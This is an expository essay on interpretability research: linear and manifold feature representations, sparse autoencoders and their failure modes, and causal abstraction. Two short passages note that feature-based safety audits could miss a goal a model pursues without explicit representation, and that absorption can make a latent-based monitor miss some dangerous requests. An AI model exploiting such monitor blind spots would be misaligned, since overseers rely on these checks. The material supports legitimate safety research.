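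Two interventions support the claim that the model uses this curve. Removing its subspace had a large effect only when the next token was a line break. In a prompt with a character count of 42, replacing the average activation for that count with the average for another changed whether the model broke the line, even when the replacement was limited to the six dimensions. Attention heads detect the end of a line by rotating the curve for the current count against a similar curve for the line width, so that the two match up when the difference between the count and the width falls in a certain range.

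In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) suggest that a network may represent a property along a curve, even though a straight line would use fewer dimensions, because the curve lets the next layer compute more. Suppose a property *z* runs from 0 to 1. If a layer stores only *z*, a weighted sum can rise or fall with *z* but can't single out the middle. If the activation follows a curve with coordinates *z* and *z*², the weights 4 and −4 give 4*z* − 4*z*², which is 0 at both ends and 1 in the middle, so a linear operation can pick out values near one half.

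Modell and colleagues also generalise the formula. In their version, each feature contributes a strength multiplied by a vector of length one, which may point in different directions within the feature's own subspace. For colour, the strength would show that the text involves a colour, and the direction would show which one. If each feature's direction is fixed, the formula reduces to the original hypothesis.

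Modell and colleagues define a feature as a set of possible values with a distance between any two, such as the hues on a colour wheel or the years of a century. Under this definition, the feature is what is represented, and the curve in activation space is what represents it. In GPT-2 small, the years of the twentieth century lay along their curve in almost perfect calendar order, with a rank correlation above 0.99. The day and month circles in Mistral looked less tidy in the paper's three-dimensional plots, because they also bend through the third dimension.

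The wider formula needs a limit on the size of the subspaces. If one "feature" can fill the whole activation space, every network satisfies the formula, because any vector is a length multiplied by a direction. The formula has content only if the subspaces are small and the strengths behave like intensities.

Within about a year, the term "linear representation hypothesis" had come to cover these results, which had first looked like an exception to it. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, state the hypothesis as the claim that models encode concepts as directions that form multidimensional manifolds. A reader who sees that a result "supports the linear representation hypothesis" now has to check which version the writer means.

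Lists of latents remain useful alongside the curves. Gurnee and colleagues first noticed the character count through ten latents, each active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. Interpolating between neighbouring latents reproduces the curve closely, so the ten latents and the curve describe the same thing. The curve is simpler and makes the comparison with the line width easier to follow, but fitting it takes a lot of work, and researchers have to know which variable they are looking for.

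A tidier curve may not make a better model, either. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), models fine-tuned directly on line breaking missed by 4.6 characters on average, while models trained to arrange their counts along an idealised helix missed by 7.3. Over counts from 20 to 300, direct training raised alignment with the helix only from 0.18 to 0.19, while the helix-trained models scored 0.34. The smooth shape in a diagram may leave out irregularities that the model needs. Olah warned in 2024 that what looks like noise around a clean projection may be essential to the geometry.

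### A network that stores order by size

All these shapes are compatible with addition and scaling. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), by Csordás, Manning and colleagues, describes a better candidate for a non-linear representation. They trained gated recurrent networks to repeat sequences of up to nine random tokens. These networks read a sequence one token at a time and keep a single running activation, so before a network starts repeating, its activation has to hold every token and their order.

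One linear solution is to give each position its own subspace. The smallest networks appear to use the same directions for every position and to mark the position by the size of the token's vector. Suppose token A is (1, 0), token B is (0, 1), and the network multiplies the first token by 1, the second by 0.1 and the third by 0.01. The sequence A, B, A becomes (1.01, 0.1). To read the sequence, you find the largest component, which gives A, subtract (1, 0), and repeat with what remains. The researchers call this an onion representation because you have to peel off the outer layers to reach the inner ones.

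They tested three explanations by trying to change the stored tokens and checking whether the network repeated the altered sequence. The first assumed a subspace for each position, and the second a subspace for each pair of neighbouring tokens. The third assumed an "onion" representation, which stores the token at each position at a different magnitude.

| Size of the activation | Subspace per position | Subspace per pair | Onion |
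|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

All the networks could do the task, and even the smallest repeated 95% of sequences perfectly. The search for subspaces also worked on small control networks of a different design, so a flaw in the method probably doesn't explain its failure here.

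The onion is still a sum, so it meets the addition requirement, but it fails the scaling requirement. In the example, multiplying "A in third place" by ten gives "A in second place", so length encodes position and can't also encode intensity. No direction represents "the third token is A". This contradicts the strong form of the hypothesis, that networks represent everything linearly, and changing the number of dimensions per feature doesn't resolve the contradiction.

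A determined defender could choose other features. If the features are "amount of A" and "amount of B", the activation (1.01, 0.1) is perfectly linear, and the order of the tokens sits in the digits of the two amounts. But someone who wants to change the third token gets no help from that list and has to work out the code in the digits anyway. (The opposite danger, that a sufficiently flexible non-linear map can find almost anything in an activation, belongs to the later discussion of variables. The onion intervention was fairly constrained, since it used one scaling rule for all the tokens.)

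It is less clear how much this matters for language models. The networks in the experiment were tiny, they weren't transformers, and the larger ones also had linear solutions. Csordás and colleagues present the result as proof that nonlinear codes are possible, and as a reason to look for them, since most causal experiments intervene only on linear structures.

Features in language models may not always combine by addition either. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) studies how models represent the mean and spread of a distribution. The best direction for a probe rotates as the mean changes, which fits a curved manifold and is still compatible with addition. But the paper also tries to treat mean and spread as independent contributions that add up, and it raises the possibility that the two interact non-linearly. If they do, that would count against addition, the part of the hypothesis that Olah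 considered deeper.

### Is everything in the model a feature?

A network could represent many things linearly and still do much of its computation in some other way. In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith distinguishes the weak linear representation hypothesis, that networks represent some things as directions, from the strong one, that they represent everything this way. He considers the weak version well supported. The strong feature hypothesis is the strong version plus the assumption that each direction has a single meaning people can understand. If it were true, a large enough catalogue of features would describe the whole model.

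Smith doubts both. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, which has a clear role in the program but doesn't represent anything in the input or output. A network may have similar variables, and a researcher who looks only at the inputs that activate them would struggle to interpret them.

One objection to the strong linear hypothesis draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that a system can know something without storing it anywhere as a separate item. For example, a chess program may choose a move because a search through thousands of positions favoured it, without storing that reason anywhere. Similarly, a network could use a collection of habits to follow the rule for how knights move, with no direction representing the rule.

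This matters for a safety plan that Elhage and colleagues had raised, which was to list all of a model's features and check that none is dangerous. If a model can pursue a goal without representing it explicitly, a complete list of its features could miss that goal. Smith doesn't think this makes the search for features pointless. Researchers may well find examples of worrying behaviour even if the strong hypothesis is false, but they can guarantee that a model is safe this way only if the hypothesis is true.

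Some readers who replied to Smith's essay thought he had been too cautious. One asked whether the MLP layers of any transformer were already a counterexample, since they are non-linear by design. Smith agreed that this was the most straightforward reading, but pointed out that under the account in "Toy Models of Superposition" these layers might still be doing approximate arithmetic on directions, with everything else as noise. Another reader had found that steering works badly for many concepts, and took this as weak evidence that models don't represent them linearly. That inference is shaky, because steering could also work badly if the direction was poorly chosen, as Wattenberg and Viégas suggest.

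A third reply argued that we should expect directions where a network has to make a yes-or-no decision at some layer, because there will be a direction perpendicular to the boundary between the two answers. Where the network only has to combine things, it can use larger subspaces. Smith thought theoretical arguments like this had some force, but that the best reason to believe in linear representations was the number of robust examples people had found.

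*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. It calls the strong claim "almost certainly false" for transformer language models, while noting that single directions predict and control sentiment, truthfulness, refusal and other properties over a useful range. But its strong claim requires every feature to be a direction that is also universal, scalable and disentangled from the others, so a feature that fails any one of these requirements refutes it. The evidence it cites includes work by Engels and colleagues, whose circular features are evidence only against the single-direction requirement, and Smith's essay, which presents an argument rather than an experiment.

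In a later review of his post, Smith wrote that he should have called it "the strong feature hypothesis is wrong", and that the field had since moved away from the view. He had come to think that any version in which features must have human meanings fails, because if a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, we still have to explain how the feature understands the concept. He found it more defensible to say that networks mostly compute with directions and to leave open what the directions mean, though he remained sceptical of that too.

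## Are the units found by sparse autoencoders features?

Researchers who think a network computes with directions can look for them with a probe, which finds one direction at a time for a property they already have in mind. A sparse autoencoder instead learns thousands or millions of directions at once, without labels. Much of what people have reported about features in language models since 2023 comes from this method. The papers that made it popular called the learned units, or latents, "features" from the start.

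### How a sparse autoencoder works

The autoencoder is a small network with two halves. The encoder turns an activation *x* into a much longer list of numbers, one per latent. For each latent it takes the dot product of *x* with a learned vector *e*, adds a learned constant *c*, and turns a negative result into zero:

*f* = ReLU(*e* · *x* + *c*)

The decoder has one direction *d* per latent, each of length one. It rebuilds the activation approximately by adding up these directions, each multiplied by its latent's number, plus a fixed vector *b*:

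rebuilt activation = *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

Training adjusts all the learned numbers to reduce a loss with two terms:

loss = (distance between the original and rebuilt activations)² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + *f*₃ + …)

The reconstruction term measures the error. The sparsity term grows with total latent activity, so it is usually smaller for a description with a few active latents than for one with many. The directions need a fixed length because otherwise the autoencoder could halve every *f* and double every *d*, which would reduce the sparsity term without changing the rebuilt activation.

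In a layer with two neurons, a dictionary that contains the direction (1, 0) can rebuild the activation (2, 0) with a single latent at strength 2. A dictionary with only (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), the "French" and "question" directions from earlier, needs two latents, at strengths 1.2 and 1.6. Both reconstructions are exact, so the reconstruction term is zero in each case. The sparsity term is 2λ with one latent and 2.8λ with two, so training favours (1, 0) if activations like this one are common.

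Researchers choose the dictionary size and the value of λ, and there is no agreed way to tell whether the choice was right. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, looked for a simple measurement of whether an autoencoder was working and found nothing satisfactory. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used the training loss as a stand-in for such a measurement but had little confidence that it was the best one.

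The autoencoder's loss does not measure meaning or how the model later uses the activation. Bricken and colleagues saw this as an advantage, because a direction's effect on the output can then serve as a separate check. They also deliberately chose a fairly weak method, with an encoder similar in form to an MLP layer, because a more powerful algorithm might extract information that the model itself cannot access.

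"Towards Monosemanticity" describes an earlier attempt to train language models whose neurons each had a single meaning, and concludes that this approach doesn't work. Suppose four properties are equally common, never occur together, and are each followed by a different word. The model has one neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron is on only for the first property, the model predicts the next word with certainty a quarter of the time and otherwise gives three words equal probability, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for two of the properties, the model always gives two words equal probability, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favors the neuron with two meanings, even though there is no superposition.

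### How latents came to be "features"

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. One neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The researchers trained autoencoders on 8 billion activations, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents, and examined one with 4,096 latents in most detail. Many of its latents, such as one that responded to Arabic script, were much easier to describe than the neurons.

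They justified the name by reasoning that if many directions in the model are interpretable, there is probably a basic set of meaningful directions from which the others are made, and wrote "we call these directions features". A feature in this sense is something the model has, whether or not anyone finds it. But the paper also uses the word for each entry that the autoencoder learns. Bricken and colleagues said they were agnostic about whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. Little of that caution remains in later phrases such as "the model has a feature for Arabic". Anthropic's summary of *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) simply introduces the new units as "called features". The title of *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) implies that the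 features were there before the autoencoder.

Templeton and colleagues defined "feature" both ways within a few paragraphs. They first described features as meaningful concepts that networks represent as directions, then wrote that they "refer to the units of this high-dimensional layer" of the autoencoder as features. Under the second definition, every latent is a feature, including the useless ones. The researchers trained three dictionaries on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, and counted a latent as dead if it stayed inactive over 10 million tokens.

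| Latents in the dictionary | Dead | Left over (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

So "34 million features" describes the size of the autoencoder. Reconstructions from the live latents also left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained.

The case for calling particular latents features is much stronger. One latent in the smallest dictionary became active when a short Python program used a variable misspelt as "rihgt". It also responded to the same mistake in two other programming languages, to division by zero and to invalid inputs, but not to "rihgt" in an English sentence. The researchers fixed the latent at chosen values while the model ran. At three times the latent's usual maximum, the model produced an error message for a correct program. At minus five times the maximum,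 the model responded to a faulty program with the output it would have produced without the fault. The latent's activity predicts a property of the input, and changing that activity changes the output in a matching way, so the latent meets even Barez and colleagues' demanding definition of a feature.

Values that far outside the normal range show what a direction can do, but they are only indirect evidence of what it does in ordinary use. *Scaling Monosemanticity* also reports a measurement at normal strength for another latent, which is active on functions that add numbers. When the model worked through code that included an addition, this latent was among the ten with the strongest estimated influence on the answer.

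Templeton and colleagues said they had picked their first examples for being straightforward. They also compared 100 random latents with 100 random neurons. Another model, Claude 3 Opus, wrote an explanation of each and used it to predict new activations, and its predictions were significantly better for the latents. Most latents also did not simply duplicate a single neuron, since for 82% of those tested, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent.

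It was harder to show that a latent covers everything its name suggests. The researchers could check that the Golden Gate Bridge was present in the text when the "Golden Gate Bridge" latent was strongly active. They would have needed an unbiased collection of texts mentioning the bridge to check that the latent is active for all such texts. They managed only a basic test, in which the latent responded to the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages.

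### Bigger dictionaries give different latents

The latents change with the size of the dictionary. In a dictionary of 512 latents, Bricken and colleagues found one for base64, a way of writing computer files as ordinary letters and digits. They found three in a dictionary of 4,096 and many more in one of 16,384. They called this feature splitting.

The three latents followed real distinctions. One responded mainly to letters and another to digits. The third, which at first puzzled the researchers, responded to strings that decode into readable text. Unlike the other two, the digit latent made another digit less likely to come next. The model's tokenizer joins neighbouring digits into one token, so a single-digit token is never followed by another digit. Other splits also affected predictions. A latent for "the" in mathematical writing made words such as "denominator" more likely, while a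 finer one for "the" in writing about machine learning did the same for "dataset" and "classifier".

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an idealised set of features, and that a smaller dictionary summarises that set. If so, the size of the dictionary sets the level of detail, and the choice matters less than it seems to. But the latents they found didn't form a neat tree, since some split and then merged with parts of others as the dictionary grew.

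Absorption is a more serious problem for the map comparison, and the sparsity term causes it. Suppose a model has one direction for "starts with S" and another, at right angles, for the word "short". The activation for "short" has one unit of each. A dictionary with these two directions needs two latents for the word, so the sparsity penalty is 2λ. If the "short" direction is replaced with one halfway between the two, a single latent at strength 1.41 can rebuild the same activation, and the penalty falls to 1.41λ. Other words that start with S still use the general latent. Because "short" always starts with S, the replacement never causes an error, so the total loss is lower.

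The general latent no longer activates on "short". A researcher who looks at the words that do activate it will see that they all start with S and name it for that, but the latent misses the S words that other latents have absorbed. Barez and colleagues use the same example to explain why absorption makes latents unreliable as detectors. A monitor that uses a latent to detect dangerous requests could miss the kinds that are common enough to have latents of their own.

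David Chanin and colleagues measured these effects in *A is for Absorption* (2024), using Gemma Scope, a public collection of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models. They tested for latents that represent a word's first letter, a property that is easy to verify. To detect splitting, they trained probes on only a few latents. For the letter L, a probe with two latents did much better than a probe with one, so the property had split between latents. For N, adding a second latent made little difference. Splitting was more common in sparser dictionaries, and absorption was more common in wider and sparser ones. This is consistent with the calculation above, since a wider dictionary has room for more specific latents and a stronger penalty increases the saving from each.

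Leask and colleagues (2025) tested whether sparse autoencoders find canonical units, meaning a unique and complete list of parts that don't divide further. If larger dictionaries approached such a list, their latents should become more basic. Latents from a larger dictionary could improve a smaller one, so the smaller one was incomplete. But when the researchers trained a second autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary, many of the latents split into more general ones. A latent for Einstein, for example, split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". A larger dictionary therefore adds missing information, but it also adds latents that combine things a smaller dictionary had listed separately.

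### Other seeds and untrained networks

An autoencoder's training starts from random numbers generated from a seed. If the autoencoder finds units that the model already has, two training runs that differ only in their seed should give roughly the same dictionary.

Bricken and colleagues reported encouraging results from a harder version of this test, in which the language models also came from different seeds. They matched each latent in one dictionary with the latent in the other whose activity was most similar. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for the closest neurons. Latents with similar activity didn't always have similar effects. The pair for Arabic script had a correlation of 0.91 in activity but only 0.23 in how they changed the scores for possible next tokens. The researchers thought most of the disagreement concerned tokens that were already too unlikely to matter.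 A measure that accounted for which token actually came next agreed much better with the activity.

Later evidence is less encouraging. Drawing on work by Paulo and Belrose, Barez and colleagues report that autoencoders trained on the same data with different seeds often share fewer than half their latents. Frequent latents with a clear meaning tend to reappear, while rare ones vary a lot. These results are compatible with the median correlation of 0.72, because half of the latents had no counterpart with a higher correlation, and several latents could have had the same closest match. A few famous latents may well appear every time while many others change.

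The claim that a direction in a model tracks code errors is about the model, so other people can test it with any method. But the claim that the model has three features for base64 depends on the dictionary, and someone who trains another dictionary may get a different number.

As an even more basic control, Heap and colleagues (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing, and found latents that looked interpretable. Joshi and colleagues cite this as evidence that automated interpretability scores can be high even for random structure. This can happen because the text itself has structure. A random network still produces similar activations whenever it reads the same word, so a latent can respond to that word consistently, and a description such as "the word 'bridge'" will predict its activity well.

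Given the control, a good description of when a latent is active doesn't show that training gave the model anything corresponding to that latent. The control is a weaker objection to the code-error experiments, because changing the latent made the model write a suitable error message, which a random network can't do.

### A comparison with known variables

Researchers usually have no list of a model's real variables to compare with a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) addresses this by using a task that others had already studied closely. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary". Earlier work indicated that the model relies on three facts about such sentences: the recipient's name, the name that occurs twice,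 and which of the two comes first.

The researchers built a reference dictionary from these facts. The vector for "the recipient is Mary" was the average activation over all prompts with Mary as the recipient, minus the average over all prompts. To change the recipient from John to Mary, they subtracted John's vector from an activation and added Mary's. They counted an edit as accurate if the model then predicted the same next word as it did when they patched in the activation from a real prompt with Mary as the recipient. They called these vectors "features". They usually called the entries of the autoencoders "latents", but sometimes called them "features" too.

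The test was whether removing one of an autoencoder's latents and adding another produced the same change. A dictionary could pass this test without separating the three facts. If it had about 100,000 latents, it could have one for every combination of names and order. Swapping one of those for another would always work, but it would replace the entire activation. Makelov and colleagues therefore also measured how much of the activation each edit removed.

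The original kind of autoencoder did much worse than the reference dictionary. Two newer designs, gated and top-*k* (described below), were competitive with it, especially when the researchers picked whichever latents worked best for each edit. They did less well when the latents were chosen because their activity matched the name in question, so the latents that give the best control may not be the ones with the clearest labels. In a control experiment, autoencoders whose decoder directions were left at their random starting values did significantly worse, which shows that the trained autoencoders had learned something about the task.

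The good results came from favourable conditions. The successful autoencoders were trained only on sentences of this type, and autoencoders of the original design did even worse when trained on ordinary web text. For the top-*k* design, the researchers allowed three active latents per activation, matching the three known facts, but someone exploring an unfamiliar model wouldn't know that number. The reference dictionary also depends on which variables people choose, and the researchers mention that other choices are possible.

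Makelov and colleagues didn't require each latent to match one vector in the reference dictionary. Several latents might each represent "the recipient is John" in different sentences, and a researcher could still use them to change the name. By this standard, a dictionary can be useful even if none of its entries corresponds exactly to a variable that people would list.

### Is there one true decomposition?

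Sharkey and colleagues describe the aim of dividing up a network as carving it "at its joints". The metaphor implies that a network has one correct set of parts, whether or not anyone has found them. If it does, splitting suggests that autoencoders haven't found those parts yet.

Williams and colleagues use splitting as their main example of how this assumption affects research. Experimenters get coarser or finer latents depending on their settings, have no principled way to choose between them, and conclude that something has gone wrong. But biologists explain a reflex by the firing of nerve cells, and the firing by the opening of channels in the cell membrane, without concluding that nerve cells were the wrong parts. Similarly, a dictionary with one latent for base64 and a dictionary with three could both be correct, the first for finding encoded files and the second for predicting the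 next character.

Defenders of split latents can add that dividing inputs into cases is a legitimate way to explain something. A tax guide with separate chapters for employees and the self-employed is as accurate as one long rule, and may be easier to use. The cases are informative if the system treats them differently, as the language model does with digits and letters in base64. If it treats them all the same way, the list hides a simpler rule, as the list of four object types did in the eggs-and-cubes example.

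These replies deal well with splitting but not with absorption. Someone who accepts that there are many correct descriptions can still say that "starts with S" is an incorrect description of a latent that doesn't activate on "short". An explanation by cases also has to cover all the cases. A researcher could fix the description by listing every latent that activates on words starting with S, but would have to find them all, and nothing in the general latent's label shows that any are missing.

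The dependence on seeds falls somewhere in between. Two different dictionaries can both be good descriptions if both pass the same tests, so the difference alone doesn't discredit either. But the claim that the model itself uses the latents needs further evidence. Joshi and colleagues say that a sparse dictionary shows one way to rewrite the activations but doesn't establish that it is the only way.

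This caution has a mathematical basis. Even if activations really are combinations of a few directions from some true dictionary, training is guaranteed to recover it only under certain conditions. In classical dictionary learning, one condition is that the directions don't overlap much. Suppose the true dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). The activation (1.4, 1.4) could be 1.4 times each of the first pair, or one unit of each of the second. Both descriptions use two directions, but the sparsity term is 2.8λ for the first and 2λ for the second. The autoencoder therefore uses the second, even if the network produced the activation from the first pair. Barez and colleagues think substantial overlap is probably unavoidable in large language models. They recommend presenting a dictionary as one valid approximate decomposition, without claiming to have found the true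 features.

Every latent counts as a feature if "feature" means a direction, since every latent has a direction. Some latents also predict a property and influence the output as expected, and the experiments for a few of them are convincing. Being in the dictionary doesn't guarantee that a latent does both, and a different dictionary may represent the same property with other latents.

### Newer dictionaries

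Few researchers still rely on the original design, which Barez and colleagues describe as mainly a baseline for comparison by 2026. One of its known faults is shrinkage, which means that the sparsity penalty makes every latent's value too low. If a direction is present at strength *a* and its latent has the value *f*, the loss is (*a* − *f*)² + λ*f*, where λ*f* is the penalty. This loss is smallest when *f* = *a* − λ/2, so with *a* = 2 and λ = 0.4, the latent's value is 1.8.

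Several newer designs avoid this. A gated autoencoder computes whether a latent is active separately from how strong it is. A top-*k* autoencoder keeps the *k* largest values and sets the others to zero, so it needs no penalty on strength. A JumpReLU autoencoder learns a threshold for each latent and leaves values above it unchanged. Gemma Scope 2, a collection of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models, uses JumpReLU. Researchers at OpenAI have trained top-*k* autoencoders on GPT-4.

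Better reconstructions haven't made the dictionaries stable. Barez and colleagues warn that dictionaries trained from two seeds of the same design may differ more than dictionaries of two different designs, and that few published comparisons have checked for this. Better accuracy and sparsity also don't reliably improve results on practical tasks. Limiting the number of active latents still encourages absorption, because using a single latent for "short" frees a slot for something else.

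Transcoders, another family of tools, learn to reproduce a layer's output from its input instead of rebuilding one activation. Researchers use them to draw graphs of how latents influence each other, a topic that belongs under circuits. The survey by Barez and colleagues also calls transcoder units "features", so the usage that began in 2023 now extends to units that describe a computation rather than a stored activation.

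In some recent work, researchers train a second model, usually a copy of the one under study, to describe an activation in ordinary language rather than as a list of units. These descriptions avoid the problem of latents splitting, but they don't identify which part of the activation they are about. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that a system can pass standard benchmarks for such descriptions without access to the internals of the model it describes.

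The most direct attempts to fix the instability change the language model. Miller and colleagues (2026) fine-tune it together with the autoencoder, while pushing the autoencoder's directions closer to right angles with each other. When the directions overlap so little, each activation has only one description in terms of them, and training can recover it reliably. However, the units belong to the altered model, so a company that used this method to study a model it had already released would be studying a slightly different one.

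Joshi and colleagues recommend sparse shift autoencoders, which use more informative data without changing the language model. They learn from pairs of texts that differ in some properties, without labels for which ones. Under stated assumptions, the method provably recovers the properties that vary, apart from their order and scale. But the properties must vary separately. If every pair that differs in sentiment also differs in topic, the method can't separate the two.

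## Is a feature a variable in the network's computation?

In a third sense of the word, a feature is a variable in the algorithm that the network runs. A dictionary of latents can rebuild an activation accurately without picking out these variables. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as a node in a causal graph, which is a diagram of quantities and the rules for calculating each one from others. A node has an input side, which gives its value for each input, and an output side, which gives the effect of that value on the answer. Under this definition, as under Barez and colleagues', a direction with only one of these sides isn't a feature.

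### Recovering source code from a compiled program

This sense fits Olah's comparison of a network to a compiled program, in which the architecture corresponds to the processor that runs the code, and neurons or directions correspond to the program's variables. You learn little from a line such as *y* = *x* + 5 until you know what *x* and *y* mean, which depends on how the rest of the program uses them. Similarly, a weight describes how one activation affects a later one, and nobody can interpret it without knowing what both activations stand for.

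Variables also help people understand programs that have too many possible inputs to examine one at a time. A program that takes ten whole numbers between 1 and 100 has 10²⁰ possible inputs, but a programmer can still understand it because the code describes its behaviour in far fewer lines. Olah hopes that researchers can understand a network through its weights in the same way, once they have divided its activations into parts that they can understand separately. He thinks having such parts matters more than whether the network is modular. A program written as one giant function might be hard to read, but he finds the idea of a program without meaningful variables "terrifying". He suggests defining features as the "independent units" that make up a representation, although he admits that this definition is fuzzy.

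Reverse engineering a trained network differs from reverse engineering a compiled program because nobody wrote source code for the network. If a programmer kept the source code of a compiled program, anyone can check a reconstruction against it. For a trained network, several algorithms might describe it equally well, or no short algorithm might describe it at all. Researchers therefore need a way to test a proposed algorithm without an original to compare it with.

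### Causal abstraction, step by step

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, connect this problem to the old philosophical question of what it takes for a physical system to carry out a computation. An early answer was that the system's states must match the program's states at each step. Critics replied that if you can choose the matching freely, almost any object runs almost any program. Causal abstraction is stricter because the match must also hold when someone intervenes on the system.

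The test has four steps:

1. Write the algorithm as a set of variables, with a rule for calculating each one from others.
2. Assign a part of the network to each variable, with a way of translating that part's activation into the variable's value.
3. Run the algorithm on one input, the source, and record the value of a variable. Then run it on another input, the base, with the recorded value in place of the variable's own. Do the same in the network with the part assigned to that variable.
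4. Compare the two answers, and repeat for many pairs of inputs.

Step 3 is an interchange intervention. In the network, it is the same operation as activation patching, but the algorithm predicts exactly what answer the network should give after the patch. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps in which the network gives the predicted answer.

*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses the task of adding three numbers *X*, *Y* and *Z*, each from 1 to 10, in GPT-2 small. The model may add two of them first and keep the result as an intermediate sum *P*, but there are several possibilities for what *P* is. Suppose the base is 2 + 3 + 4 = 9 and the source is 5 + 1 + 9 = 15. Each version of the algorithm predicts a different answer when *P* moves from the source to the base:

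| What *P* holds | *P* in the source | Predicted answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| *X* + *Y* | 6 | 6 + 4 = 10 |
| *Y* + *Z* | 10 | 2 + 10 = 12 |
| *X* + *Z* | 14 | 14 + 3 = 17 |
| *X* + *Y* + *Z* | 15 | 15 |

If the network answers 10, the copied part behaves like *X* + *Y*. But a single swap can mislead. With the source 5 + 1 + 7, the answer would be 10 whether the copied part behaves like *X* + *Y* or *Y* + *Z*, so the experimenter needs to test many pairs of inputs.

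The part of the network that holds *P* need not be a neuron. For example, a layer might have two neurons, *a* = 0.6*P* + 0.8*Z* and *b* = 0.8*P* − 0.6*Z*, where *P* is *X* + *Y* and the network's answer is 1.4*a* + 0.2*b*. The activation is (6.2, 1.6) for the base and (10.8, −0.6) for the source. Copying only *a* from the source into the base gives an answer of 15.44, and copying only *b* gives 8.56. Neither is the predicted 10, so neither neuron is *P*. But the component along the direction (0.6, 0.8) is 5 for the base and 6 for the source. Moving the base activation one unit in this direction, to match the source, gives (6.8, 2.4) and an answer of 10.

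In practice, nobody knows the direction in advance. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) uses distributed alignment search, which learns a rotation of the activation space, adjusting it until swaps produce the answers that the algorithm predicts. Each swap rotates the activation, replaces some of the new coordinates and rotates it back. Learning the rotation makes the search much more powerful than checking neurons one at a time, but it also means the method is trained to produce the result it is used to find.

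A variable can also correspond to a group of neurons. Geiger and colleagues describe a small network that checks whether the inputs in each of two pairs match, then outputs whether the two results are the same. One neuron computes ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) and another computes ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁). Both are zero only when *x*₁ = *x*₂, so together they represent the variable "the first pair matches". A later row of neurons doesn't correspond to any variable in the algorithm.

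They also show that which variables a system has depends on how you relabel it. Take a circuit that outputs whether two pairs give the same result, where the result for a pair is whether its items match. The circuit stores the first pair's result in one place and the final answer in another, but never stores the second pair's result. Those two values still determine the second result, which is the same as the final answer if the first pair matches and the opposite if it doesn't. A reversible relabelling therefore turns this circuit into one that compares the two results. Whether the circuit "has" a variable for the second pair depends on whether such relabellings are allowed.

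### A network that adds round a clock

Modular addition is one of the best-understood behaviours of neural networks. It works like adding hours on a clock, where nine o'clock plus five hours is two o'clock. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues analysed a one-layer transformer trained on this task and found that it placed numbers on circles and added their angles.

On a twelve-hour clock, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. The cosine of the total comes from a standard formula:

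cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B*

In this example, the formula gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, which is the cosine of 60°, the angle for two o'clock. Ten o'clock has the same cosine, but a similar formula for the sine distinguishes them. Both formulas multiply sines and cosines, and it isn't obvious how an MLP layer could do that, since its neurons only take weighted sums and apply a ReLU.

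The researchers first checked this step by running every possible input. The layer's output fitted the products well, but they didn't explain how the layer produced it. One of them later guessed the method after studying other toy networks. Any product can be written as a difference of squares, *xy* = (*x* + *y*)²/4 − (*x* − *y*)²/4. For 3 × 2, this is 25/4 − 1/4 = 6. Several ReLUs can approximate the curve of the square function with short straight lines, so a layer could multiply this way.

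The guess was plausible but wrong. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) found that the layer approximates an integral, in the way that you can estimate the area under a curve by adding up thin strips. An identity of this type, for a total angle *S* and a candidate answer at angle *C*, is

∫ ReLU(cos(*S*/2 + φ)) cos(*C* + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(*S* − *C*)

with φ running once round the circle. The right-hand side is largest when *C* equals *S*, so the correct answer gets the highest score. Each neuron contributes the strip for one value of φ, and no neuron multiplies anything.

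All three accounts include the numbers on circles, which look like real variables of the network. The second account was mistaken in treating the squares as variables too. An interchange intervention on the layer's inputs or outputs couldn't have revealed this mistake, because all three accounts give the same inputs and outputs for the layer. Researchers had to explain the individual neurons to find it.

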